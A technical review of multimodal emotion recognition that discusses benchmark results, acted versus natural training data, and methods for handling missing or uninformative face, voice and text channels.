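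Training a model to detect enjoyment in a user with a serious face requires self-reports, which are awkward to collect. Asking users after each conversation gives one label for perhaps fifty turns, but asking after every turn would disrupt the conversation. Users may also misremember or answer out of politeness. A reasonable compromise is to have observers label the turns and to collect self-reports from a smaller group of users to estimate how often the observers are wrong.

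### The Interspeech 2025 challenge

Recognising emotion in natural speech is still hard, even with very large training sets. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between 93 research teams on the MSP-Podcast collection. In the first task, teams chose among eight labels: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral. In the second, they predicted ratings from 1 to 7 for arousal (calm to active), valence (negative to positive) and dominance (weak to strong).

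The teams had 84,260 training clips from 2,112 speakers and 31,961 development clips, according to *MATER* (2025), which describes one of the entries. The 3,200 test clips were balanced across the eight labels, so guessing would score 12.5 per cent.

*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry for the first task, which had a macro-F1 of 43.2. The best systems clearly beat the organisers' baselines but had similar scores. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single model with a macro-F1 just over 40 beat more than 95 per cent of submissions.

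The winning team combined 14 models. Most of them took features from a speech encoder and from a language encoder that read an automatic transcript. To find out what helped, the team changed one part of the recipe at a time in four of the models and tested them on a balanced set of its own:

| Version | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 42.1 |
| One label per clip in place of all votes | 38.9 |
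| Channels combined only at the end | 39.6 |
| No blending of training examples | 40.9 |
| No training on arousal, valence and dominance | 41.2 |
| No second stage with balanced classes | 41.6 |

Using all the votes helped most. It also let the team train on about 20,000 clips that had no agreed label, so some of the gain may come from the extra data.

Transcripts also helped. The best model with voice and text scored 44.0 on the team's own test, while the two audio-only models scored 39.4 and 40.3. Combining all 14 models raised the score to 47.2, a modest gain for a product that has to answer in real time.

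These scores are probably too high for quiet users, because the organisers left clips without an agreed label out of the test set. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) reports this exclusion and describes the second task's winning entry, whose developers included such clips in their training data.

Entries in the second task were scored by the concordance correlation coefficient,

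CCC = 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))²)

where x is the model's ratings and y the annotators'. It is 1 for perfect agreement. A model that plays safe by predicting values near the middle gets a low score even if it ranks the clips correctly. The winner averaged 0.61 over the three ratings, compared with 0.53 for the best entry in the 2024 challenge. Ratings may suit quiet users better than named emotions, because "slightly negative and calm" is a possible answer and the model doesn't have to choose between sad and neutral.

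### Choosing a source of data

No source of recordings is best in every respect:

| Source | What the developer gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Acted | Every emotion in equal numbers, clean sound, few privacy problems | Exaggerated expression, especially in the face |
| Elicited | Genuine reactions at known moments, with consent | Mild emotions, because little is at stake |
| Podcasts | Hundreds of hours and thousands of speakers | Speakers with an audience, no video in the main collection |
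| Call recordings | Real customers with real problems | Few emotional turns, and strict limits on consent and sharing |
| Pilot users | The product's own users, cameras and microphones | Small numbers, and a working or simulated product |

Emotional turns are so rare in real calls that labelling becomes expensive. Only seven of the 298 utterances in the six help-desk calls that Kawaoto and colleagues tested were angry. At that rate, a developer who wanted 200 angry utterances would need to label about 8,500 utterances from some 170 calls, which would take 42,500 ratings with five listeners per utterance. Listening only to calls that ended in a complaint would save much of this work, but it would leave out callers who switched to another company without complaining.

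Elicited recordings are easy to label for system failures, because the experimenter knows when they happened. If a simulated assistant ignores a request at a set moment, the user's next turn can go into the training set as "after a failure" without anyone guessing at the user's feelings. Batliner and colleagues warn that people in such experiments only pretend to need the information, which makes them more cooperative than customers, and that even a slight change in the application can alter how people talk. Even a small pilot with the actual product is therefore worth running, and its data should go toward testing before training.

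In practice, researchers mostly use whatever data is already available. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated purposes of 88 papers on speech emotion recognition with the data they used. The most common purpose was to make machines respond better to people. None of the six most popular datasets was built for that purpose, and four of them are acted. The IEMOCAP dataset appeared in 41 per cent of the papers, including at least one paper for each stated purpose.

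The mismatch is clearest in health care: of the 16 papers that gave it as a purpose, 11 tested almost entirely on acted speech. Researchers have also become less likely to record their own data since 2016. The audit covers a random sample from well-known journals and conferences, so the exact shares could differ elsewhere. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that shared collections make results comparable, but a better score on IEMOCAP is weak evidence that a system will work for patients.

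### New dialogue datasets

Three recent datasets for audio-visual dialogue are much larger than IEMOCAP, but they also favour expressive speakers.

The 400 hours of face-to-face Mandarin conversation recorded for *EmotionDialogCN* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) are acted data by this report's definitions, although the paper describes them as spontaneous. The speakers were 119 professional actors with an average age of 26. Each pair improvised from a situation, some prompts and an intended emotional tone while a director supervised the recording.

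The researchers matched the frequency of 18 emotions to a survey of daily life, with an average deviation of 0.64 compared with 5.65 for an earlier dataset. This improves P(y), the base rate of each emotion, although people may feel different things when talking to a machine. It doesn't improve P(x|y), how people show a given emotion. The words in the dialogues also revealed emotions unusually clearly. The best text model recognised 71 per cent of emotions, while the best voice and face models each recognised 63 per cent. A model trained on these dialogues may learn to rely on people putting their feelings into words.

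*From Natural Alignment to Conditional Controllability in Multimodal Dialogue* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-DIA, a dataset of 360 hours of dialogue from more than 200 films and nine television series. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the descriptions of relationship, tone and style. Scores for emotional intensity averaged 6.8 from Gemini and 5.2 from human raters. For their benchmark, the researchers selected 309 highly expressive dialogues, which averaged 7.8 from Gemini and 5.7 from human raters.

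Gemini's higher scores are a reason to check automatic labels before training on them. In *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Dutta, 2026), Gemini 3 labelled one utterance as happy although all six human annotators had heard fear. One example doesn't establish an error rate, but a developer can easily measure the rate on a few hundred clips.

Ahn, Park and colleagues (2026), in *JAVIS*, went further and generated the faces. Their JAVIS-Syn dataset has 334 hours of synthetic talking-face video, about 85 per cent of it from dialogues with emotion labels that specified the expression to generate. The rest is closest to ordinary use of an assistant. It shows the assistant answering with a neutral face, but includes the user's questions only as audio.

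Expressive recordings suit the main purpose of MM-DIA and JAVIS-Syn, which is to teach systems to produce lively speech and faces. Developers take a risk when they use the same recordings to teach a system to interpret its users' speech and faces.

### Mixing acted and natural data

Acted recordings are still useful for emotions that are rare in natural speech. In the podcast experiment by Kawaoto and colleagues, an extra round of training on acted clips more than doubled the F1 score for anger. But combining all the available data doesn't always improve performance.

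Kumawat and Routray, in *Improving speech emotion recognition with data expression aware multi-task learning*, trained the same model on the scripted half of IEMOCAP, on the improvised half, and on both:

| Training data | Accuracy on scripted speech | Accuracy on improvised speech |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| Improvised | 47.7 | 58.9 |
| Both | 50.6 | 54.7 |

Training on the matching half gave better results each time than training on the pooled set, which was about twice as large as either half. The researchers call the improvised half spontaneous, but the same performers recorded both halves. The size of the effect is uncertain because the two halves also differ in their mix of emotions and the test covered only one of five recording sessions.

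They then trained a model to do two things at once: recognise the emotion, and recognise whether the clip was acted or spontaneous. The model minimises

loss = (1 − α) × emotion loss + α × data-type loss

where α sets how much the second task counts. With features from the wav2vec 2.0 encoder, accuracy rose from 67.7 to 72.8 per cent on IEMOCAP and from 50.8 to 59.0 on BAUM-1, a small Turkish collection.

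Recognition improved mostly for strong emotions. On IEMOCAP, the share of angry clips recognised rose from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, but the share of neutral clips recognised fell from 75.5 to 72.7. At those rates, a system processing 950 neutral turns and 50 angry ones would recognise 6 more angry turns but mislabel 26 more neutral ones. For a product whose users are mostly calm, the added errors may outweigh the benefit.

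The method also works best when both types of speech come from the same source. When Kumawat and Routray took acted speech from one collection and spontaneous speech from the other, the model distinguished them 98 per cent of the time, probably by language and recording conditions. Emotion accuracy then rose by only 2 to 3 points. A developer could avoid this problem by asking pilot users to act out a few lines into the same microphone after their ordinary session.

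### Weakening expressions and adding neutral examples

Another remedy is to weaken acted clips. Just multiplying the facial movements or pitch changes by 0.4 doesn't imitate a quiet user, because it also shrinks the random variation. In the anger detector from the previous section, actors' cues averaged 2 in angry turns and 0 in neutral ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying everything by 0.4 leaves the two groups two standard deviations apart, as easy to separate as before.

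A better imitation moves the emotional clips towards neutral and keeps their variation:

weakened cue = original cue − (1 − k) × (emotional mean − neutral mean)

With k = 0.4, the angry average falls to 0.8 and the standard deviation stays at 1, as in the example of users who show 40 per cent as much as actors. A detector trained on equal numbers of these weakened clips and neutral ones would put its threshold at 0.4 instead of 1. It would catch 66 per cent of users' angry turns rather than 42, but wrongly flag 34 per cent of neutral turns rather than 16. This training doesn't make anger easier to separate from neutral speech, but it gives the model a more accurate estimate of how angry users look, so the model no longer treats a still face as strong evidence of calm.

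The closest measured result comes from Manifold MixUp, the blending step in MEDUSA. It mixes the internal features of two training clips and mixes their labels in the same proportion, so a blend of 40 per cent angry and 60 per cent neutral is labelled 0.4 angry and 0.6 neutral. Removing this step lowered macro-F1 from 42.1 to 40.9, but the clips were paired at random and nobody tested the models separately on less expressive speakers. A developer can instead use real recordings of moderate expression. RAVDESS, for example, contains acted clips at normal and strong intensity, and a developer can leave out the strong ones.

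Weakened versions of acted expressions can't reproduce the expressions of people who show emotion differently, such as the woman in the earlier example who lowers her brows when she is happy. Training examples of these expressions have to come from recordings of users.

Neutral examples should also come from users, and should include the moments a model is likely to misread, such as when someone is thinking about an answer, reading a screen or waiting for a slow reply, or when an older person's face is at rest. Clips of actors told to look neutral don't include these moments. "Thinking" may deserve its own label, since pensive faces were much more common than happy ones in the virtual-coach study.

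The proportion of neutral examples also sets the base rate built into the model's outputs. If a developer trains on equal numbers of neutral and angry clips but only 5 per cent of users' turns are angry, the developer has to multiply the model's odds of anger by 0.05 / 0.95. An output of 80 per cent (odds of 4) then becomes 17 per cent (odds of 0.21).

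## What missing, noisy and uninformative channels cost

A user's face can stop being useful to a system in three ways. The face channel is *missing* if she turns away from the camera, *noisy* if she sits in poor light, and *uninformative* if she looks at the camera in good light but her face hardly moves.

| | Missing | Noisy | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical causes | Face out of frame, nobody speaking, camera off for privacy | Poor light, blur, background voices, a bad connection | Still face, level voice, neutral words |
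| Can software detect it? | Yes, the face tracker reports that it found nothing | Usually, from the tracker's confidence or the level of background noise | Not from the quality of the signal |
| What the model should do | Leave the channel out | Give the channel less weight as quality falls | Give it the small weight that recordings of users justify |

The model shouldn't permanently drop an uninformative channel, because someone who has kept still for ten minutes may frown when something goes wrong.

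An uninformative channel can do as much damage as severe noise without triggering any warning. In the earlier anger detector, actors' angry and neutral turns were two standard deviations apart (d = 2), and quiet users' turns were 0.8 apart. Suppose a bad microphone adds random noise to the actors' cue, with a standard deviation s times the cue's normal variation. The separation falls to

d / √(1 + s²)

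Reducing it from 2 to 0.8 requires an s of about 2.3, which means noise more than twice as large as the cue's normal variation. An ordinary quality check should detect that much noise, but it would pass the quiet user's clean recording.

### What a second channel is worth

Developers often add channels in the hope that one will make up for another. D'Mello and Kory (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems*, measured how much this helped in 90 published systems. They compared each system with its own best single channel:

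gain = 100 × (combined − best single) / best single

| Data | Systems | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acted | 47 | 12.7% |
| Induced (elicited) | 25 | 8.2% |
| Natural | 18 | 4.6% |

These gains are relative. If the best single channel is right 60 per cent of the time, adding a second would raise accuracy to 67.6 per cent at the rate of gain for acted expressions and 62.8 per cent at the rate for natural ones. Thirteen of the 90 systems gained 1 per cent or less, or lost accuracy.

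The difference between acted and natural data was statistically significant, but it comes from comparing different studies, which also varied in their sensors and target emotions. The gains from combining channels are probably overestimated, because D'Mello and Kory used the most accurate method when a study tried several, and 62 per cent of the systems did not keep test speakers out of the training data.

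The gain from a second channel is probably smaller in natural recordings because that channel is much weaker than the first or largely repeats it. Weaker cues alone would not explain the difference. In the anger-detector example, with equal numbers of angry and neutral turns, a second independent cue of the same strength as the first would raise accuracy from 84.1 to 92.1 per cent for actors and from 65.5 to 71.4 per cent for quiet users, a relative gain of about 9 per cent in both cases.

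Later results are only a loose test of the pattern. *Emotion Recognition in Multi-Speaker Conversations* (2025) and *Quality-Controlled Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2025) describe systems that add voice and video to words and were tested on the actors in MELD and IEMOCAP. *MMED* (2025) adds sound to video of micro-expressions (very brief, slight facial movements). The users in the virtual-coach study by Palmero and colleagues are the most like ordinary users.

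| Test | Best single channel | Combined | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Speaker Conversations*, MELD | 66.1 | 67.8 | 2.6% |
| *Multi-Speaker Conversations*, IEMOCAP | 68.7 | 72.4 | 5.4% |
| *Quality-Controlled*, MELD | 57.9 | 64.3 | 11.1% |
| *Quality-Controlled*, IEMOCAP | 66.0 | 74.1 | 12.3% |
| *MMED* | 78.5 | 81.9 | 4.3% |
| Virtual coach, labels from the voice | 67 | 68 | 1.5% |
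| Virtual coach, labels from the face | 68 | 73 | 7.4% |

The gains for the two systems tested on actors differ by 7 to 9 points on the same collection, about as much as the 2015 averages for acted and natural data differ. The gains are larger when the text model is weaker, so a developer can make a second channel look valuable by comparing it with a poor baseline. Even in the system with the larger gains, adding video to words and voice gained only about 2 points. *Self context-aware emotion perception on human-robot interaction* (2024) reports no benefit from combining face and voice.

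Adding a channel also enlarges the network, which can itself improve results. To check for this, a developer can pair each recording with a second channel taken from elsewhere. In *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026), which includes such a control, adding gesture improved on speech alone by 2.6 points, and the benefit depended on what the gestures contained.

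### Coverage in a classroom

A second channel may help more as a backup than by improving accuracy. In *Accuracy vs. Availability Heuristic in Multimodal Affect Detection in the Wild*, Bosch, Chen and colleagues (2015) recorded 133 American pupils playing a physics game in a school computer room. Cheap webcams filmed their faces, and the game logged their actions. Trained observers watched one pupil at a time and made 1,838 judgements, of which 78 per cent were "engaged" and the rest were frustrated, bored, delighted or confused.

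The researchers built a detector for each state and tested it on pupils who were not in its training data. When both channels worked, the AUC averaged 0.667 for the face alone, 0.574 for the game log alone and 0.671 for the two together, so adding the game log barely improved on the face alone.

The software could use the face in only 65 per cent of cases, because pupils moved, covered their faces or sat in poor light. The log was usable in 94 per cent of cases. It was empty when pupils watched an instructional video or stopped playing, so a missing channel can be a clue to someone's state. The combined system worked in 98 per cent of cases, because it needed only one of the two channels.

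To compare the designs over all cases, count each moment a system can't process as a coin toss:

overall score = coverage × AUC + (1 − coverage) × 0.5

| Design | Coverage | AUC where usable | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 65% | 0.667 | 0.61 |
| Game log only | 94% | 0.574 | 0.57 |
| Combined | 98% | 0.637 | 0.63 |

The combined system's score of 0.637 is the average of its five detectors over every case they could process, including the hard ones with no face. The face detector scores higher, but after accounting for coverage, the combined system's advantage over guessing is about a quarter larger (0.134 against 0.109). These adjusted figures are approximate because the single-channel AUCs come only from moments when both channels worked.

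The combined system's AUC was 0.694 when the face was available and 0.583 when it wasn't. The average of those figures, weighted by how often each case occurred, is about 0.66, but the AUC for all cases together was 0.637. This is probably because an output of 0.7 means something different with a face than without one. A product that uses a single alert threshold for both cases would have the same problem.

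The system had a separate detector for each channel and a final classifier that weighed their outputs. When a channel was missing, Bosch and colleagues entered a probability of 0.5 for it. They had trained the detectors on equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so 0.5 counted as no evidence either way. Entering 0 or 1 gave worse results.

When the tracker loses the face, a common shortcut is to fill in zeros for the facial movements, which makes a missing face look the same as a still one. In a model trained on actors, this causes the same error that cut the probability of anger from 50 to 9 per cent in the earlier example.

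The 65 per cent also overstates how often the face was useful, because a still face counts as available. The face detector's AUC was 0.869 for delight but only 0.594 for boredom and 0.573 for confusion. The delight figure rests on about 20 moments, but one would expect this difference if the face helps mainly when pupils smile broadly.

### Irrelevant input and absent input

Language models that accept sound and video can do worse with an irrelevant channel than with none. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, tested three of them without extra training. Each model always received the transcript and up to ten earlier lines of dialogue. The researchers then added the matching voice and video, or substituted a clip from another conversation in the same collection. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

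| Collection and model | Words only | Words and voice | Words, voice and video | Words with unrelated voice and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD, Qwen2.5-Omni | 61.9 | 63.2 | 62.8 | 58.2 |
| MELD, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 36.6 | 40.7 | 36.6 | 33.0 |
| MELD, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 41.6 |
| IEMOCAP, Qwen2.5-Omni | 49.8 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 45.4 |
| IEMOCAP, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 43.0 |
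| IEMOCAP, MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 45.1 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 46.0 |

Adding voice to the words improved accuracy in all six tests, significantly in four. Adding the correct video as well lowered accuracy in five of the six, even though the people on screen were actors. A system that degrades gracefully would not lose accuracy when a channel is added.

Unrelated sound and video lowered accuracy below the words-only score in five tests, significantly in four of them. Only MiniCPM-o on IEMOCAP showed a gain, which was small and depends partly on how one counts failed outputs. For Qwen2.5-Omni on MELD, the correct sound and video raised accuracy by only about 1 point, but swapping them for unrelated ones changed 19 per cent of its answers, so a channel can strongly influence a model's answers while adding little accuracy.

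An unrelated clip is a harsher test than a still face because it contains someone else's words and emotions, so the losses of 3 to 4 points are probably larger than a quiet user would cause. They do show that a channel unrelated to the person being assessed can still make these models perform worse.

*EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why video adds so little. The researchers measured each channel's contribution by averaging the accuracy it added to every combination of the others. Words, voice and video contributed about equally when they agreed, but video's share fell from 33 to 21 per cent when they conflicted. Most video tokens showed background or parts of the picture that didn't move, and the model spread its attention thinly across them. When the researchers masked everything except the person, video went from lowering accuracy to raising it. Cropping the picture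 this way is easy and worth trying, although it can't add movement to a still face.

### Partial and complete loss in MIME

Cameras often lose only part of a face. *Face Is Not All You Need* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents the MIME benchmark, which tests intermediate levels of loss. It has 2,000 clips from social media and four existing video collections, with seven emotions in roughly equal numbers, so random guessing would score about 14 per cent. The researchers removed facial detail from some clips, degraded the face more heavily in others, and in others removed the sound, the whole picture, or the sound along with part of the face.

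They tested seven multimodal language models without extra training. Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Nothing lost | Facial detail lost | Face heavily degraded | No video | No sound | Facial detail and sound lost | Face heavily degraded, no sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 48.1 | 41.5 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 48.1 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 42.5 | 46.0 | 35.6 | 50.3 |
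| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.1 | 51.0 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 38.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.1 | 48.7 | 42.7 | 42.6 | 43.5 | 35.1 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.1 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 31.8 | 23.1 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 23.8 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 49.5 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 22.8 | 26.0 | 31.1 | 43.5 | 25.0 | 20.7 | 31.9 |

Accuracy fell most when clips lost both facial detail and sound. Compared with intact clips, it was 12.5 points lower for Qwen3.5-Plus, 10.3 for Doubao, 9.0 for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.1 for Gemini. Losing facial detail alone made no consistent difference. Jia and colleagues conclude that body language, setting and sound compensate for missing facial detail.

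The table only partly supports that conclusion. When the face had lost its detail, removing the sound lowered the four stronger models' scores by 8 to 14 points. When the face was more heavily degraded, removing the sound lowered scores by at most 1 point, and both Qwen models improved. It would be odd for sound to matter less when the face is harder to see.

The most likely explanation is that each condition uses different clips. The published percentages imply groups of about 160 to 400 clips that add up to roughly 2,000, so some groups may be harder than others. The largest drops also have a margin of error of about 8 points. A more reliable test would run every clip through all seven conditions.

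The small GPT models did about twice as well on clips without video as on clips with every channel intact. This is unlikely to be only because the clips without video were easier, since the four stronger models did slightly worse on them. Video seems to have hurt the small models' performance more than it helped.

Models also labelled too many clips "neutral". Gemini's recall of 68 per cent and F1 of 0.41 for neutral clips imply that only about 29 per cent of its "neutral" labels were correct. For GPT-5 nano, the share was about 20 per cent. A dialogue system with this bias would treat many upset users as calm when the evidence was poor.

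### A two-channel model with one channel left

When a model loses a channel, some of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable because information has gone. The rest comes from how the model learned to use the two channels together. Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, separated these by comparing three conditions:

- **Both–both:** trained and tested on text and images
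- **Text–text:** trained and tested on text alone
- **Both–text:** trained on text and images, then tested on text alone

The drop then splits in two, much as signal loss and transfer loss did:

both–both minus both–text = (both–both minus text–text) + (text–text minus both–text)

The first bracket is how much the missing images would have helped, and the second is the loss that a model trained on text alone would have avoided.

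Sui and colleagues tested nine model designs on three tasks: spotting hateful memes, classifying chest X-rays with their reports, and judging whether a sentence fits a picture. The models trained on both channels did worse on text than the text-only models in all 27 combinations. Some F1 scores were:

| Task and design | Both–both | Text–text | Both–text | Value of images | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
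| Sentence and picture, cross-attention | 86.6 | 81.9 | 66.4 | 4.8 | 15.5 |
| Sentence and picture, BLIP-2 | 81.7 | 77.5 | 70.6 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Memes, cross-attention | 68.8 | 68.4 | 57.6 | 0.4 | 10.8 |
| X-rays, concatenation | 86.4 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Memes, gated fusion | 68.0 | 67.9 | 67.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

On average the drop was 4.7 points, of which 3.3 were avoidable. A few large gaps account for much of that average, and the median avoidable loss was 1.4 points. Several of the smallest gaps are within the variation between training runs. The worst cases included designs with cross-attention, in which each channel's internal representation draws on the other's. The effect also occurred when the text was removed instead, with a cross-attention model doing 2 to 4 points worse than a model trained on images alone.

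The proposed cause is geometric. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and responds more strongly to some directions in that input than to others. The few strongest directions define a *subspace*, roughly the patterns the layer is best at detecting. Sui and colleagues measured the angles between the subspaces of the two-channel and text-only models. In the cross-attention model for sentences and pictures, the average angle was 16 degrees in a layer that combines the channels, but only 2 degrees in the final classifier. Training on both channels had apparently made the combining layer respond more strongly to patterns that text alone doesn't produce.

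Across the 27 combinations, larger rotations went with larger drops (a correlation of 0.91, after adjusting for differences between families of models). To test whether rotation caused the drops, the researchers also rotated one layer part of the way back towards the text-only model. For the cross-attention model on sentences and pictures, which had the largest drop, this raised the score on text alone from 66.4 to 74.4 and left performance with both channels almost unchanged. For BLIP-2 on the same task, it changed the score by 0.01 points. Rotation in one layer therefore explains some of the loss in some designs.

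These tasks involve images and text, not emotion, and the models weren't trained with missing images, so the gap for a face-and-voice model could be larger or smaller. A developer can measure it by removing the face input from the combined model and comparing the result with a model trained on voice alone. If the voice model does better, the product should switch to it whenever the tracker loses the face. The classroom system avoided the problem by training a separate detector for each channel. Neither arrangement helps when the face is visible but motionless, because the tracker detects it and the system doesn't switch.

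## Training a model to cope without a channel

A developer can train one model to work with whatever channels it receives, instead of building a separate detector for each channel. Researchers use six main methods to do this. They nearly always test these methods by deleting inputs from recordings, which shows how a model performs when the face is missing but not when it is present and still.

### Fixed and random missing tests

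In a *fixed missing* test, researchers remove the same channels from every test clip. A system that uses words, voice and face video has seven test conditions: all three channels, each pair, and each channel alone. In a *random missing* test, researchers remove channels at random from each clip. *Modality-Aware Contrastive and Uncertainty-Regularized Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares the fixed test to a failed audio sensor and the random test to a poor signal or transmission errors.

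*MissMAC-Bench* (2026) defines the missing rate as

missing rate = (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / (N × U)

where N is the number of clips, U is the number of channels and k_i is how many channels clip i has lost. Every clip keeps at least one channel, so with three channels the rate can't exceed two-thirds. Researchers usually round this to 0.7, as *CyIN* (2026) does.

An average missing rate doesn't show how often each channel is missing. In the classroom study by Bosch and colleagues, the face was unusable 35 per cent of the time and the game log 6 per cent, an average of about 20 per cent. A test that removed channels at random at that rate would remove the face from only about 20 per cent of clips. *MissBench* (2026) therefore tests equal and unequal missing rates separately.

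Plotting the score against the missing rate gives a *degradation curve*. The left end is the score with every channel present, and the slope shows how quickly the model loses accuracy. The right end should be compared with the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. When each clip keeps only one of three channels, the score should be close to the average of the model's three single-channel scores.

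Some researchers reduce the curve to the area beneath it:

area = Σ ½ (v_i + v_(i+1)) × (p_(i+1) − p_i)

where v_i is the score at missing rate p_i. Suppose one model scores 80, 70 and 50 at rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores 70, 70 and 60. Both have an area of 67.5, but the first is better for a product that rarely loses a channel.

The number of models used to produce the curve also matters. *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts* (Zhong, Huan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that need a new model for each missing rate from those that train one model for all rates. A product's missing rate can't be known in advance, so it needs the second kind.

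### Modality dropout

*Modality dropout* hides channels at random during training so that the model learns to work without them. For each clip, the software draws a mask (a list of ones and zeros saying which channels to keep), blanks the others, and adjusts the model according to its error. The loss is an average over masks:

loss = average over clips of Σ_m P(m) × ℓ(f(m · x), y)

Here m is a mask, P(m) is its probability, f(m · x) is the model's prediction from the channels that remain, and ℓ measures how far that prediction is from the label y. If the software drops face and voice independently, each 20 per cent of the time, the model receives both in 64 per cent of cases, only the face in 16 per cent, only the voice in 16 per cent and neither in 4 per cent. When both are dropped, developers usually restore one.

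Sui and colleagues note that a blanked channel can be represented by a row of zeros, a special marker or a learned placeholder. For facial movements, zeros can be mistaken for a still face, and a marker or placeholder avoids this confusion.

Dropout adds almost nothing to the computing cost, but it can lower accuracy when every channel works. *AffectVerse* (2026) measured this trade-off. The last column below combines its figures, assuming that each gap is in percentage points and starts from that model's own score with every channel:

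| Chance of dropping a channel | Accuracy lost with every channel present | Further loss with a channel missing | Total loss with a channel missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.12 | 5.12 |
| 0.15 | 0.57 | 1.89 | 2.46 |
| 0.30 | 1.95 | 0.66 | 2.61 |

Dropping channels 30 per cent of the time in training gives the smallest gap between performance with full input and performance with a channel missing, but only because the model has become worse with full input. It does no better than the 15 per cent model when a channel is missing. On these figures, the 15 per cent setting is worthwhile if a channel is missing more than about 18 per cent of the time in use.

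Training with dropout doesn't always lower a model's score on full input. *PULSE* (2026) reports a test on motion and eye-tracking sensors worn during daily activities. With 30 per cent dropout, the full-input score changed from 0.460 to 0.480, a difference that could be chance. When motion capture was missing, dropout raised the score by 0.056.

### Rebuilding the missing channel

Reconstruction methods fill the gap with an estimate. In *Missing-by-Design*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a generator network for each channel. It takes the features of the available channels and a learned list of 128 numbers describing what the missing channel is usually like, and it produces substitute features. During training the real features are available, so the generator can minimise

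reconstruction loss = average of |rebuilt features − real features|²

The developer adds this to the ordinary emotion-recognition loss, along with terms that keep the features well organised. In use, the generator has to run whenever a channel is missing.

The main weakness is that the same words and voice can go with many faces. Suppose that people who say "that's great" in a certain tone raise their lip corners by 3 points half the time and not at all the other half. The estimate with the smallest squared error is 1.5 points, which matches neither case. Because the generator has only the words and voice, it can't add information about the user's state that they don't already contain. If it was trained on actors, it will give a less expressive user the actors' average smile.

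Training models to cope without a channel has had modest results. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) found that three elaborate methods, including a reconstruction method called IMDer, performed similarly to a simple baseline on medical data at every missing rate. According to the paper, the instructions in IMDer's public code are to start from a model trained on the complete version of the same data, which a developer whose recordings have always had gaps couldn't do.

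Fu and colleagues also cover users who withdraw permission for a channel. Their software looks for weights that help to rebuild that channel but matter little otherwise, then zeroes them or adds noise to them. By default, it changes at most 3 per cent of the model, and it produces a record of the changes. If many users will refuse a camera, training a model without video is simpler.

### Learning from a teacher with every channel

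In *distillation*, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Here the teacher receives all the channels and the student receives only some, so the student learns what the teacher would have concluded without having to rebuild the missing input. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *State-Anchored Complete-View Distillation for Robust Conversational Multimodal Emotion Recognition*, describe a version called CoRe-KD. They train the teacher on complete clips and freeze it, then hide channels from the student and minimise

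loss = label error + a × KL(teacher, student) + b × D(combined) + c × D(missing)

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Each encoder summarises its channel as a list of values μ and a list of spreads σ. D is the average squared difference between the student's lists and the teacher's. The software calculates D for the combined summary and for the student's guess at the summary of each missing channel. The constants a, b and c set the weight of each term.

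The model combines channels by giving more weight to those with a small spread:

combined μ = Σ (μ / σ²) / (1 + Σ 1 / σ²)

Suppose the model is estimating a single number, and the voice gives 2 with a spread of 1. Without a face, the combined value is 2 / 2, or 1. A still face that gives 0 with the same spread lowers it to 0.67, but one with a spread of 3 lowers it only to 0.95. The formula could therefore handle an uninformative face well if the model learned to give it a large spread. Pan, Li and colleagues caution that their spreads are not calibrated measures of uncertainty.

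Accuracies for the student, in per cent, were:

| Channels available | IEMOCAP, six emotions | MELD, seven emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Words, voice and video | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Words and voice | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Words and video | 68.6 | 68.7 |
| Words | 67.5 | 68.3 |
| Voice and video | 61.1 | 50.2 |
| Voice | 57.9 | 49.8 |
| Video | 40.4 | 48.4 |

On IEMOCAP, IMDer scored 47.1 when given only the voice, almost 11 points below CoRe-KD. It also scored 6.5 points lower with every channel present, so only part of the voice-only gap comes from how the two methods handle missing channels.

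The table provides little evidence about faces. Removing video from the full set of channels lowers the score by less than 1 point on either collection. On MELD, a program that always answered "neutral" would score 48.1, so the student gained almost nothing from video alone.

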